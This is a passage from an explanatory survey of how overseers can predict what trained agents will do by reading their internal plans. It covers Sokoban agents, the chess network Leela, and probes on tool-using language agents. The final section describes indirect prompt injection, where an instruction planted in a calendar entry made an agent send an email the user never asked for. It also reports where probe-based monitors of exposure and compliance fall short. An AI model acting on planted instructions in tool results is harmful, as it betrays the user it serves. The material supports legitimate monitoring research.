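Schmied and colleagues found that training can change this habit. After they rewarded smaller Gemma models for reasoning that led to high rewards, the models tried more of the buttons. Training a model to reason at length may have a similar effect. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that recognise the need for an external tool then call it. In one Qwen3 model, right judgement with wrong action was 43 percentage points more common than wrong judgement with right action. In the version trained to reason,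 the difference was 2 points.

Reasoning hasn't removed the problem in longer tasks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four recent models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden disruptions such as blocked ports and failing suppliers. Each week the models ordered goods and wrote down what they thought was happening. All four identified 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually in the week the disruption began.

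The researchers scored costs on a scale where a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs gets 0 and a reference program that infers the hidden troubles from the same data gets 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23, so both would have done better by following the simple rule.

The failures included both ordering too little and ordering too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port but stopped ordering by sea, because it counted goods stuck behind the congestion as if they were about to arrive. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then paid for air freight and ordered about four weeks' worth of goods, although nearly six weeks' worth was already on the way.

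Deb and Krishnan attribute such losses to poor action because the models had the right diagnosis. But a manager needs to know much more than which port is congested. Claude Sonnet 5 misjudged how the congestion would affect its deliveries, which is an error in its transition model. The reference program also had an advantage in its transition model, because it had the exact probabilities of each trouble starting and ending, while the language models had only a description in words. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from flaws in beliefs that nobody measured.

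## Sokoban: predicting moves from an agent's plan

An overseer who predicts a move from decoded beliefs also has to estimate the agent's values and how it searches. In the grids and card games, those estimates were often poor. If the agent has already worked out a plan, the overseer could read the plan instead. Several groups have tested this in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

The player walks up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls in it. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. In the experiments' standard levels, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step.

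The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against the outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. A push can earn a point and still ruin the level, for example by blocking the entrance to a corridor that the player has yet to enter. An agent that looks only a step or two ahead will make such pushes, which is why researchers use the game to study planning.

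### Predicting five moves exactly

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four agents that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. For each agent, they trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's future moves from the current board, the current move and some of the agent's internal computation.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor received |
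|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explores a learned model of the game with a fixed search algorithm | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explores a learned model of the game in a way that it also learned | Every line of play it tried |
| DRC | Has no separate model or search algorithm, but behaves as if it plans | Its hidden activations |
| IMPALA | Has no model or search algorithm and shows no sign of planning | The activations of its last convolutional layer |

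The predictor had to estimate

$$P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \dots, A_{t+5} \mid S_t, A_t, I_t)$$

where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the board, *A<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's current move, *I<sub>t</sub>* is the internal information in the table and the other *A*'s are the next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. The researchers trained each predictor on up to 50,000 moves and tested it on 10,000 others, from different levels.

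The predictor got MuZero's next five moves right 40% of the time without any internal information and 87% of the time with MuZero's plan. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, and DRC's activations gave a moderate improvement. The paper also describes the improvement for IMPALA as moderate, but the conference slides by Chung and colleagues describe it as minimal.

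Even MuZero can depart from its plan, because it searches again before every move and the new search may produce a different line of play. The later moves of a plan are also based on fewer simulations than the first, because the search divides only 100 simulations among all the possibilities.

MuZero's plan is easy to read because its designers built it to search through explicit sequences of moves. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid has no such built-in search, and their decoder rarely predicted five of the model's moves in a row correctly.

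Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activations helped because they contained a plan or only because they described the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Later studies of DRC, published between 2024 and 2026, have largely settled this question.

### The blue tile

The researchers also tested whether the same information helps the predictor forecast an event. They painted one random empty square in each level blue, which had no effect on the game. The task was to predict whether the agent would stand on the blue square within the next five steps.

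The plans of MuZero and Thinker made these predictions much better, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve them at all. Chung and colleagues think this is because the tile doesn't affect the reward, so DRC and IMPALA may leave it out of their internal representation. In that case, the tile is an unrepresented state, like the stairwell missing from the delivery robot's map. A further test gives this explanation some support, because predictions for IMPALA improved slightly when the predictor also received activations from earlier layers, which may still encode the tile.

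MuZero and Thinker represented the tile because the researchers had trained their world models to predict the image of the board, penalising any difference between the predicted image and the real one. The models therefore had to keep track of everything visible, including things with no effect on the reward. The training gave no indication of which event the researchers would ask about, and this extra training did not make the agents play worse.

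This approach covers only what the agent can see and what the world model has the capacity to represent. When the researchers made it smaller, its predictions no longer included the blue tile.

A missing tile doesn't fully explain the result for DRC, because every predictor also received the real board, including the blue tile. If DRC's activations contain its route, the predictor could have compared the route with the tile's position. But it compressed the board and the activations into separate lists of numbers before combining them, which may have made the comparison hard to learn. Some of the failure may come from the predictor's design.

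### Running a copy of the agent

An overseer can also let a copy of the agent play ahead in a simulation and see what it does. Chung and colleagues compare reading a plan to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching its behavior. The copy has the same goal, search procedure and biases as the agent, so the overseer doesn't have to identify any of them.

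For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers trained world models that the agents never used. They ran a copy of each agent for five steps in its world model and gave the result to the predictor. Its predictions of both the moves and the visits to the blue tile were more accurate than those based on the plans of MuZero or Thinker, because the learned models were nearly identical to the real game.

Simulation needs a world model that produces the kind of input the agent normally receives. This is feasible for a small picture of a Sokoban board, but much harder for the camera images of a self-driving car. If the agent itself plans with a model, the world model must also stay accurate for more steps. To simulate five steps of a MuZero agent that looks five steps ahead, it would have to be accurate for ten, because the simulated agent would still be looking five steps ahead at the end. The researchers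 did not try this.

They did test what happens when the world model is inaccurate, in three ways.

| Test | What the researchers changed | Errors in the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Cut the size of the model's main layers to a quarter | A box went through a wall, and the blue tile was missing |
| Random failures | Replaced 25% of the agent's moves with standing still | The agent gradually faded from the image |
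| Uncertain position | Displayed the agent up to one step from its real position | The agent was missing from the image |

The inaccurate model generally did less harm to predictions of the next five moves when they came from reading a plan than when they came from simulation. MuZero and Thinker plan with this model and then act on their plans, so the plans still indicate what they will do. A simulated copy of DRC receives images unlike any it saw in training, and may react to them in ways it never would in the real game.

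For the blue tile, each method was sometimes better. A plan based on a wrong model can show an agent's next moves without showing where they lead, as with the stairwell. The researchers trained only one agent of each type for each of these tests, and all four agents played badly when their position was uncertain, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### A map of arrows inside DRC

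DRC's unusual structure makes it easier to study than most networks. Each of its three layers stores a grid of activations with the same layout as the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each pass is called a tick. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue working on an earlier plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of new levels of the ordinary difficulty. They guessed that the agent would plan separately for each square of the board, and trained linear probes to read two facts about every square:

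- The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

Suppose the agent stands just to the left of a box, and the target is two squares right and two squares down from the box. The agent can push the box right twice, walk around to the square above it, and push it down twice. The box push direction is then "right" for the box's first two squares, "down" for the next two, and "never" for all others. Drawn on the board, these labels form a trail of arrows from the box to the target.

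The probe for each square received only the 32 activations at that position in one layer. At the second layer, it identified each of the four push directions with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.93. This score is 1 if the probe finds every square with a given direction and labels no others. A probe that received the square's contents instead of the activations scored 0.31 for one direction and 0 for the other three. When the probe also received the surrounding squares, no score exceeded 0.42. The agent must therefore have computed the push directions, since probes this simple could not extract them from the board.

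The arrows also show how a plan develops. Some trails begin at a box and grow forward, while others begin at a target and grow backward until they meet a box or another trail. Several trails can grow during the same tick. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box through a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, arrows for a longer route around the corridor replaced the original ones. In other levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

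The agent plans better when it has more time to compute. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded arrows more accurately predicted what it later did. They also designed levels in which an easy push onto a target would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. In the printed examples with 14-square corridors, the early plan included the fatal push, and the agent would have made it without the extra time. An overseer who read that plan could have stopped the agent before it pushed the box.

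### Making the agent take the longer route

To find out whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels the agent had to choose a path for itself, and in the other half it had to choose a route for a box. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the activations *g* at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

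Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the direction the probe learned for label *k*, such as "never" or "right". They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Where the researchers made the edit | Agent took the longer path | Agent pushed the box the longer way |
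|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Layer 3, random directions | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The agent's decoded plan changed along with its behaviour. These results are much stronger evidence than the activation patching in Arghal and colleagues' grid, because the researchers edited only specific parts of the plan and predicted which route the agent would then take. The edits also improved the agent's play. In 200 levels where it always blocked a corridor with a box unless it had extra time, some edits made it move the box out of the way and solve the level.

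Edits are less reliable in ordinary difficult levels, which may offer many routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested edits at 24,000 points in such levels. They found that simply adding the probe's direction was not enough, so they used an edit that adapts to the activations *h*:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^{2}}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

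The probe's direction is *p*, and its current reading is *h* · *p*. The edit raises this reading to a chosen level *α* unless it is already higher.

Edits to the box arrows changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases, while edits to the agent's arrows worked in only 7.1%. Many of the failed box edits would have made the agent push a box somewhere it could never leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any safe one worked, the success rate for box edits rose to 82.5%.

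Taufeeque and colleagues also found that once the edits stop, the agent usually replaces a bad plan with a better one and follows that. They had edited only the activations at the current square of the box or agent, so the rest of the activations still contained parts of the original plan. An overseer who wanted to steer the agent would have to keep editing.

### Where but not when

Their probe correctly predicted the direction of at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure leaves out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. The probe also has an easier task than Chung and colleagues' predictor, because it only has to predict which way a box will go from a given square, not when the push will happen.

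Bush and colleagues tested whether the activations also contain an ordered list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to read the agent's moves one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. The agent does not seem to represent its plan as a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

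If four boxes have routes that don't interfere, the agent could deliver them in 24 orders, and the same arrows would fit every one. It may also push one box part of the way, move another, and then return to the first. An overseer can therefore know where every box will go without knowing the next five moves. This may be one reason DRC's activations gave Chung and colleagues only a moderate improvement. Their agent also had a tenth as much training as Bush and colleagues', so its plans may have been less accurate.

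The plan is least reliable when the agent needs more time to compute it. DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan then has an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent isn't circling. It improves faster during the circle than at other times.

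The agent seems to walk in circles to gain computing time. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. An overseer who saw only the agent's movements could easily mistake the circling for confusion or a pointless habit.

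### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that an overseer can read much of DRC's plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one activation per square, so each channel forms a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. In the earlier example, this channel would be active on the box's first two squares, and a "down" channel would be active on the next two.

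To test these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from previous steps, and the number of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased what the other 37 channels had stored, and by 41.3% when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, while others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push until the agent has made the first.

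The network builds its routes with convolutions, calculations that update each square from the squares around it. Some of their weights copy a "right" activation one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box, and others copy it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker weights start a turn, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. These weights encode how a push changes a box's position, so they form part of a transition model, although nobody gave the agent a model of the game.

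The same weights can remove a route. Obstacles such as walls produce negative activations. When a route runs into a wall, the negative values spread back along it and weaken it, so another route can grow from an earlier square. To test this, the researchers found routes that were about to fade and made the negative activation next to them positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions.

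If two routes for a box start in different directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. They found similar path channels, extension weights and suppression in four other DRC agents trained from different random starting points.

Editing the path channels also gave better control than editing along a probe's directions. It changed a box's direction in 86.3% of cases (82.5% with the probe) and the agent's own direction in 53.2% (20.7% with the probe). Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan, a fault similar to one in Emneby and colleagues' first probe.

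### A preference for short routes that isn't in the goal

DRC usually takes the shortest route. Routes in its plan grow by a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the alternatives. The training reward deducts points for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the plan itself. An overseer who saw DRC take short routes might therefore wrongly infer that it values them.

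They tested this with a box that had one route of 7 squares and another of 13. They set the starting activations so that each route had only two squares left to complete. The agent chose the route of 13 squares, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, the agent chose the short one.

In terms of the formula for *a*\*, the values *V* that the agent uses to compare routes omit the step penalty, but its search procedure makes up for this in ordinary levels. An overseer who inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour in those levels would include the penalty and usually predict the right route, but would predict the wrong one in the edited case, where the long route had a head start.

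Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues call it search because the agent drops plans that would not work. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that the agent doesn't search, because they had found no value attached to each plan and no mechanism for comparing plans. The path channels partly resolve this disagreement. Their activations both mark a route and determine whether the network keeps it, so the network doesn't need a separate score for each plan. This makes the agent's goal harder to read, because an overseer can't measure how much the agent values a route separately from how far it has got in planning it.

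### Using the plan, and finding one in other agents

An overseer could easily use the decoded arrows to check for visits to the blue tile. If the agent approach map has an arrow on the tile's square, the agent plans to step there. The agent doesn't need to represent the colour, because the overseer already knows where the tile is. The same check would work for a square that the agent must not enter for reasons unknown to the agent. The check would not show whether the agent will reach the square within five steps, and the arrows for the agent's own moves are less accurate than those for boxes.

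Researchers must guess what such a plan consists of before they can read it. Bush and colleagues chose two suitable facts to probe for, and would have found little had they looked only for a list of future moves. AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI research agents the trained DRC agent and asked whether agents like it form plans. The team had no internet access and was not shown Bush and colleagues' results, but on average it recovered 75.8% of the main findings.

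The AI agents were better at finding what to probe for than at designing interventions, and they did not discover that plans grow from both ends. Bush and colleagues' paper was already public, so the AI models may have learned about it in training. But other AI research systems, built on some of the same models, recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. Du and Chung report that these systems often started by probing for unsuitable things, which held back the rest of their work.

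The method also benefits from DRC's layout. Each position in the network corresponds to a square on the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. Bush and colleagues expect many other agents to lack this correspondence. They found evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but both cases also involve grids. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC agent with 1.29 million parameters and could not explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. GPT-OSS-20B has more than ten thousand times as many parameters.

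A plan that an overseer has read correctly can still change at the next step. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route in the middle of a level, the agent found another way around. When they removed a wall and opened a better route, the agent only sometimes switched to it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses, even when the best plan stays the same. An overseer would therefore have to read the plan again after every step, and especially before any push that the agent can't undo.

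## Leela's chess network: finding a move and playing another

The Sokoban agent keeps its plan from one step to the next, and editing the plan usually changes its route. In Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, a search program normally calls the network many times to explore lines of play before the engine moves. But the network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass through its 15 layers, so it has to choose more quickly than the Sokoban agent. A program that played this way reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs reach.

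Here the network receives the board as input, so an overseer doesn't need to decode it. But if the network works out its own later moves during that single pass, the overseer may be able to read them.

### Later moves inside a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so g6 is the square of the first move and h4 is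 the square of the third.

The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers could therefore replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered board, for example one with a pawn removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that the test would pick out calculations that only the larger one makes. They then measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell:

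$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's square lowered the log odds the network gave the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential square had an average effect of only 0.55. The network's choice of its first move therefore depends on information stored on the square where its next move would land.

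Attention heads, which pass information between squares, carry this information back. One head in layer 12 often links the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting all of the head's other 4,095 links. Other heads follow the movements of one type of piece. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers cut the links leading out of its square in the "rook heads" to stop the network from computing what the rook would do there. Such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines.

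A probe can read the later move itself. It scores pairs of squares by their activations and predicts the third move's square by choosing the one that scores highest when paired with the first move's square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This accuracy is for puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is nearly forced, so the best line is also the one Leela would play. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

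*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) studied another chess network, an image model that learned to play by drawing its next move on a picture of the board. Its features also predict the opponent's reply and the model's own follow-up, most accurately about halfway through the network.

### Longer lines and second choices

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed Leela's look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes are less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they do only slightly better than on a random network. The opponent's moves don't always fit this trend, since the fourth move (the opponent's second reply) was harder to read than Leela's fifth.

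The mechanism also varies with the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that Leela has just moved, and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer matters more in lines without checkmate.

Cruz also searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and found 609 that met this and several other conditions. Replacing the activations on the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network therefore represents both lines, and what happens later in each affects its choice. An overseer who decodes a later move from such a position may be reading a line that the network will not play.

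### The correct move in the middle layers

In puzzles with one clearly winning move, Leela can represent the winning line and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading a full set of move probabilities after every layer. They used the logit lens, a technique that leaves out everything the later layers would have added and passes the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. In many puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

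The table follows two moves through one of them. Capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate in two, and moving the queen to c8 is a quiet alternative. The layers are numbered from 0.

| Layer | Queen captures on f1 | Queen moves to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Forgotten puzzles are common among hard puzzles. Using filters like those of the 2024 study, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the complete network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Leela would therefore have favored the correct continuation after the right first move.

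The network solved 88.6% of a more general set of 10,000 puzzles. Results from a later experiment imply that roughly 450 of the puzzles were forgotten, about two-fifths of the failures. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

### Whether look-ahead still ran

A correct favourite in a middle layer doesn't prove that the network looked ahead. In the example, the capture was already the favourite after layer 0, when the network had done very little processing. The early layers tend to favour captures, and the solution to a forgotten puzzle is usually a capture or a check, so these layers can be right without looking ahead.

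Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They replaced the activations on the third move's square and, for comparison, on random squares. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, the replacement on the third move's square lowered the odds of the correct move further than 95% of the random-square replacements did. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen example, cutting the single link in layer 12 reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supported the capture even though the network played another move.

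They also tested whether the later layers needed look-ahead to choose the correct move. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of these percentages are lower limits, because the information can also travel by other routes. The results support the claim that look-ahead was running, but in the remaining puzzles a general preference for attacking moves may have been enough to put the correct move first.

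### A late preference for safety

About 87% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles in the hard set involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles Leela plays a quiet move instead. To find out whether the network was becoming more cautious from layer to layer, the researchers calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change features of the position:

$$\Delta c_{\ell} = \sum_{m} \pi_{\ell}(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

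The probability of move *m* at layer *ℓ* is *π<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*m*), the current position is *s*, and the position after the move is *s<sub>m</sub>*. The score *c* comes from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish and measures one feature, such as the safety of the player's king. In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

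The researchers then edited the activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the hard set, which they had not used to choose the edit. In the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Edits in random directions had much less effect.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the solutions found by look-ahead. The experiment supports this, but the edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of its effect must come from a general push towards attacking moves, which are often right in puzzles. The researchers tested whether the edit simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the result. They don't identify how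 the network implements the preference.

The training objective does not explain the override. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when the researchers ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the sacrifice. In the terms used for the formula for *a*\*, the fault is in the search procedure, which has a bias towards safety that usually helps but is wrong in these positions.

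### An overseer who reads layer 12

In the queen example, an overseer who read the plan at layer 12 would predict a capture on f1 followed by checkmate. The network represents this line, and doing so makes the capture more likely, but it moves its queen to c8 instead.

Cutting the link in layer 12 greatly reduces the odds of the capture, which shows that the plan influences the network. But Leela wouldn't have captured on f1 with or without the link, so the intervention doesn't show that the plan controls which move it plays. The Sokoban edits are better evidence of control because they changed the route the agent took.

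Reading a later layer isn't reliable either. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still leads after the final attention step, when only one block of calculations remains. An overseer who only wants the next move can wait for the output. One who wants the later moves can compare the first move of the decoded plan with the output and discard the plan if they differ. This would catch every forgotten puzzle, but it would leave the overseer without a plan for the line Leela has chosen.

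The network's evaluations can also reveal a conflict. A second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela chose, and it gave the correct move the better winning chances in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. An overseer would have to compare the positions after each move, because the value head underestimates the winning chances in the original position, where it gives an average of 21.6% for a win and 36.3% for a loss. A useful check would also have to avoid false alarms when Leela plays its best move, which the 97.0% figure doesn't measure.

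Knowing that Leela tends to choose safe moves helps only a little in predicting when it will drop a solution. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. With an estimated 450 forgotten puzzles, these percentages imply that Leela drops about 3% of the other solutions that some layer finds and about 10% of the sacrifices, so an overseer who expected it to reject every sacrifice would usually be wrong.

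The prediction also depends on whether the network plays alone. In the full engine, the search repeatedly explores the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

*P<sub>a</sub>* is the probability the network gives to the move, *n<sub>a</sub>* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries across all moves in the position, and *Q<sub>a</sub>* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to. The factor *c* sets the weight of the network's preference. A low *P* delays a sacrifice, but once the search has tried it, a high *Q* can make it the top choice. The engine plays the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions, and in 97.8% with 800. The plan at layer 12 is therefore usually a good guide to what the engine plays after a long search, even though it is a bad guide to what the network plays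 alone.

### Puzzles and ordinary games

The puzzles come from real games but are not typical positions. Each has a single clearly winning move, often a sacrifice that a cautious player would avoid. Filtering for difficulty makes the puzzles even less typical. In Jenner and colleagues' filtered set, the opponent replied on the square Leela had just moved to in 83% of puzzles, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two hard sets combined, but that figure doesn't apply to ordinary play. The 4.5% from the general set is probably also too high for ordinary play, since many ordinary positions have several good moves and no sacrifice to miss.

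The last layers also make Leela a much better player. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of the network that each took their moves from a different layer. The version that stopped at layer 13 had an Elo rating of 1670, and the complete network had 2268. At that difference, the weaker player should score about 3% of the points. In positions from engine games, the middle layers' ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking. An overseer who predicted Leela's move from the top-ranked move in a middle layer would therefore often be wrong in ordinary games too, but usually because the later layers find a better move.

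## Tool-using language agents: detecting what the agent has read and what it will do

Unlike a chess position given to Leela, an email that a language model reads can contain new instructions for it. Many language agents act through tools, which are programs that search a calendar, send an email, delete a file or make a payment. The model writes a request to a tool, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt.

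The result of a tool call may contain text written by a stranger. If somebody has planted an instruction in a web page or a calendar entry, the agent may follow it instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In one test, a user asked for the time of the next yoga class. The calendar contained a planted instruction, and the agent's next step was to send an email the user hadn't asked for.

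An overseer could train a probe to detect exposure (the agent has read planted text) or compliance (the agent will act on that text). An agent can read a planted instruction and ignore it, so a good exposure detector may be a poor predictor of compliance.

### Detecting exposure

Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, which *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three agents that comply, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that don't. The complying agent has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking,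 so a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is too low.

It is easy to detect from an agent's hidden states whether it has been exposed to planted text. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled each case by whether the latest tool result contained planted text, regardless of what the agent did next. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on kinds of attack, tasks and system prompts that were not in the training data. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test cases.

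A probe on Qwen3-8B worked about as well on transcripts from other models as probes on those models did, so the agent's own activations aren't necessary.

An agent can produce a strong exposure signal and still comply with an attack. When Dong and colleagues tested attacks selected for their success, the probes still had AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But an overseer can use the signal to trigger a warning. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a short warning whenever the probe's score was high, and the success rate of difficult attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%.

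### The comparison a probe learns from

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether probes can also predict compliance with planted text. The study used Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking and travel tools. Of the 280 cases, the agent made an unsafe tool call in 141, ignored the planted text in 99, and saw no planted text in 40. A probe could read the activations at three points in each case, the last at the call itself.

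Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. It distinguished exposed from clean cases with an AUROC of 1.000, even when the exposed agents had behaved safely. But its AUROC for separating agents that complied from exposed agents that didn't was only 0.629, or 0.672 using just the two points before the call. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 cases where the agent ignored the planted text and in 18 of the 40 clean ones.

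An exposure detector can look like a predictor of compliance if the test includes many clean cases. Imagine a detector that gives every exposed case a score of 1 and every clean case 0. Each unsafe case outranks the 40 clean ones and ties with the 99 exposed but safe ones. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC for unsafe cases against all others is

$$\frac{40 + 99/2}{139} \approx 0.64$$

With 990 clean cases instead of 40, it would be 0.95, although the detector would still contain no information about which exposed agents comply.

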